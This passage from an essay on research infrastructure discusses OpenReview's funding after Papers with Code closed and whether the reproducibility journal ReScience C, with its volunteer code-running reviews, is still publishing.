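arXiv and OpenReview have one protection that Papers with Code lacked, which is that neither belongs to a company with a different main business. OpenReview also has users who can't easily do without it. If it failed in the middle of a review period, NeurIPS would struggle to choose its papers, so the conferences had good reason to pay when the site was in trouble. No conference had to cancel anything when Papers with Code closed.

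OpenReview still depends largely on goodwill, and the letter's signatories complain that many organisations that benefit from AI give nothing. I think a fixed yearly charge to conferences would be safer, because it would let OpenReview hire people without waiting for another attack. The $1.5 million from NeurIPS and the signatories works out at about $5.40 for each submission OpenReview handled in 2025, far less than the $100 that IJCAI charges for many of its submissions.

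### Is ReScience C still publishing?

ReScience C, the reproducibility challenge's former journal, has survived on much less and is more active than López-Moreno and colleagues thought. Its list of contents has no volume for 2024, the year after the challenge left, but publication resumed in 2025, and at least three of that year's six papers are on AI or machine learning. In February 2026, Replication Research's *Love Replications Week, Partnerships, and Initial Editorial Assessment* (2026) included the journal in a forthcoming showcase of journals that publish replications.

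ReScience C can look as though it has stopped. The latest item on its news page, a call for researchers to rerun code from papers published before 2010, dates from about 2019. The journal also has a second website, meant to replace the old system. Ouvrir la science's *ReScience C* records a French grant of €14,256 for the move and marks the project as completed, but in January 2026 the new site still showed no published papers. An editorial about the move, *ReScience C gets a makeover* (2023), had been waiting there for a review since September 2023.

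ReScience C describes itself as "independent and without a budget". It charges no fees, its editors and reviewers are volunteers, and GitHub hosts it for free. Its reviewers are also expected to do more than reviewers at the big conferences. Two reviewers must run the code, and the editors reject the submission if either can't get the stated results in time. Before accepting a failed replication, the editors contact the original authors and invite other readers to look for mistakes in the new code. It is not surprising that the journal publishes few articles, given how much unpaid work each one takes.

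Unlike Papers with Code, the journal gives every article a permanent identifier and stores its text, code and data at Zenodo, a separate public archive. Students who published a challenge report in the journal can still list it on a CV, and other researchers could still find and cite it if the journal closed.
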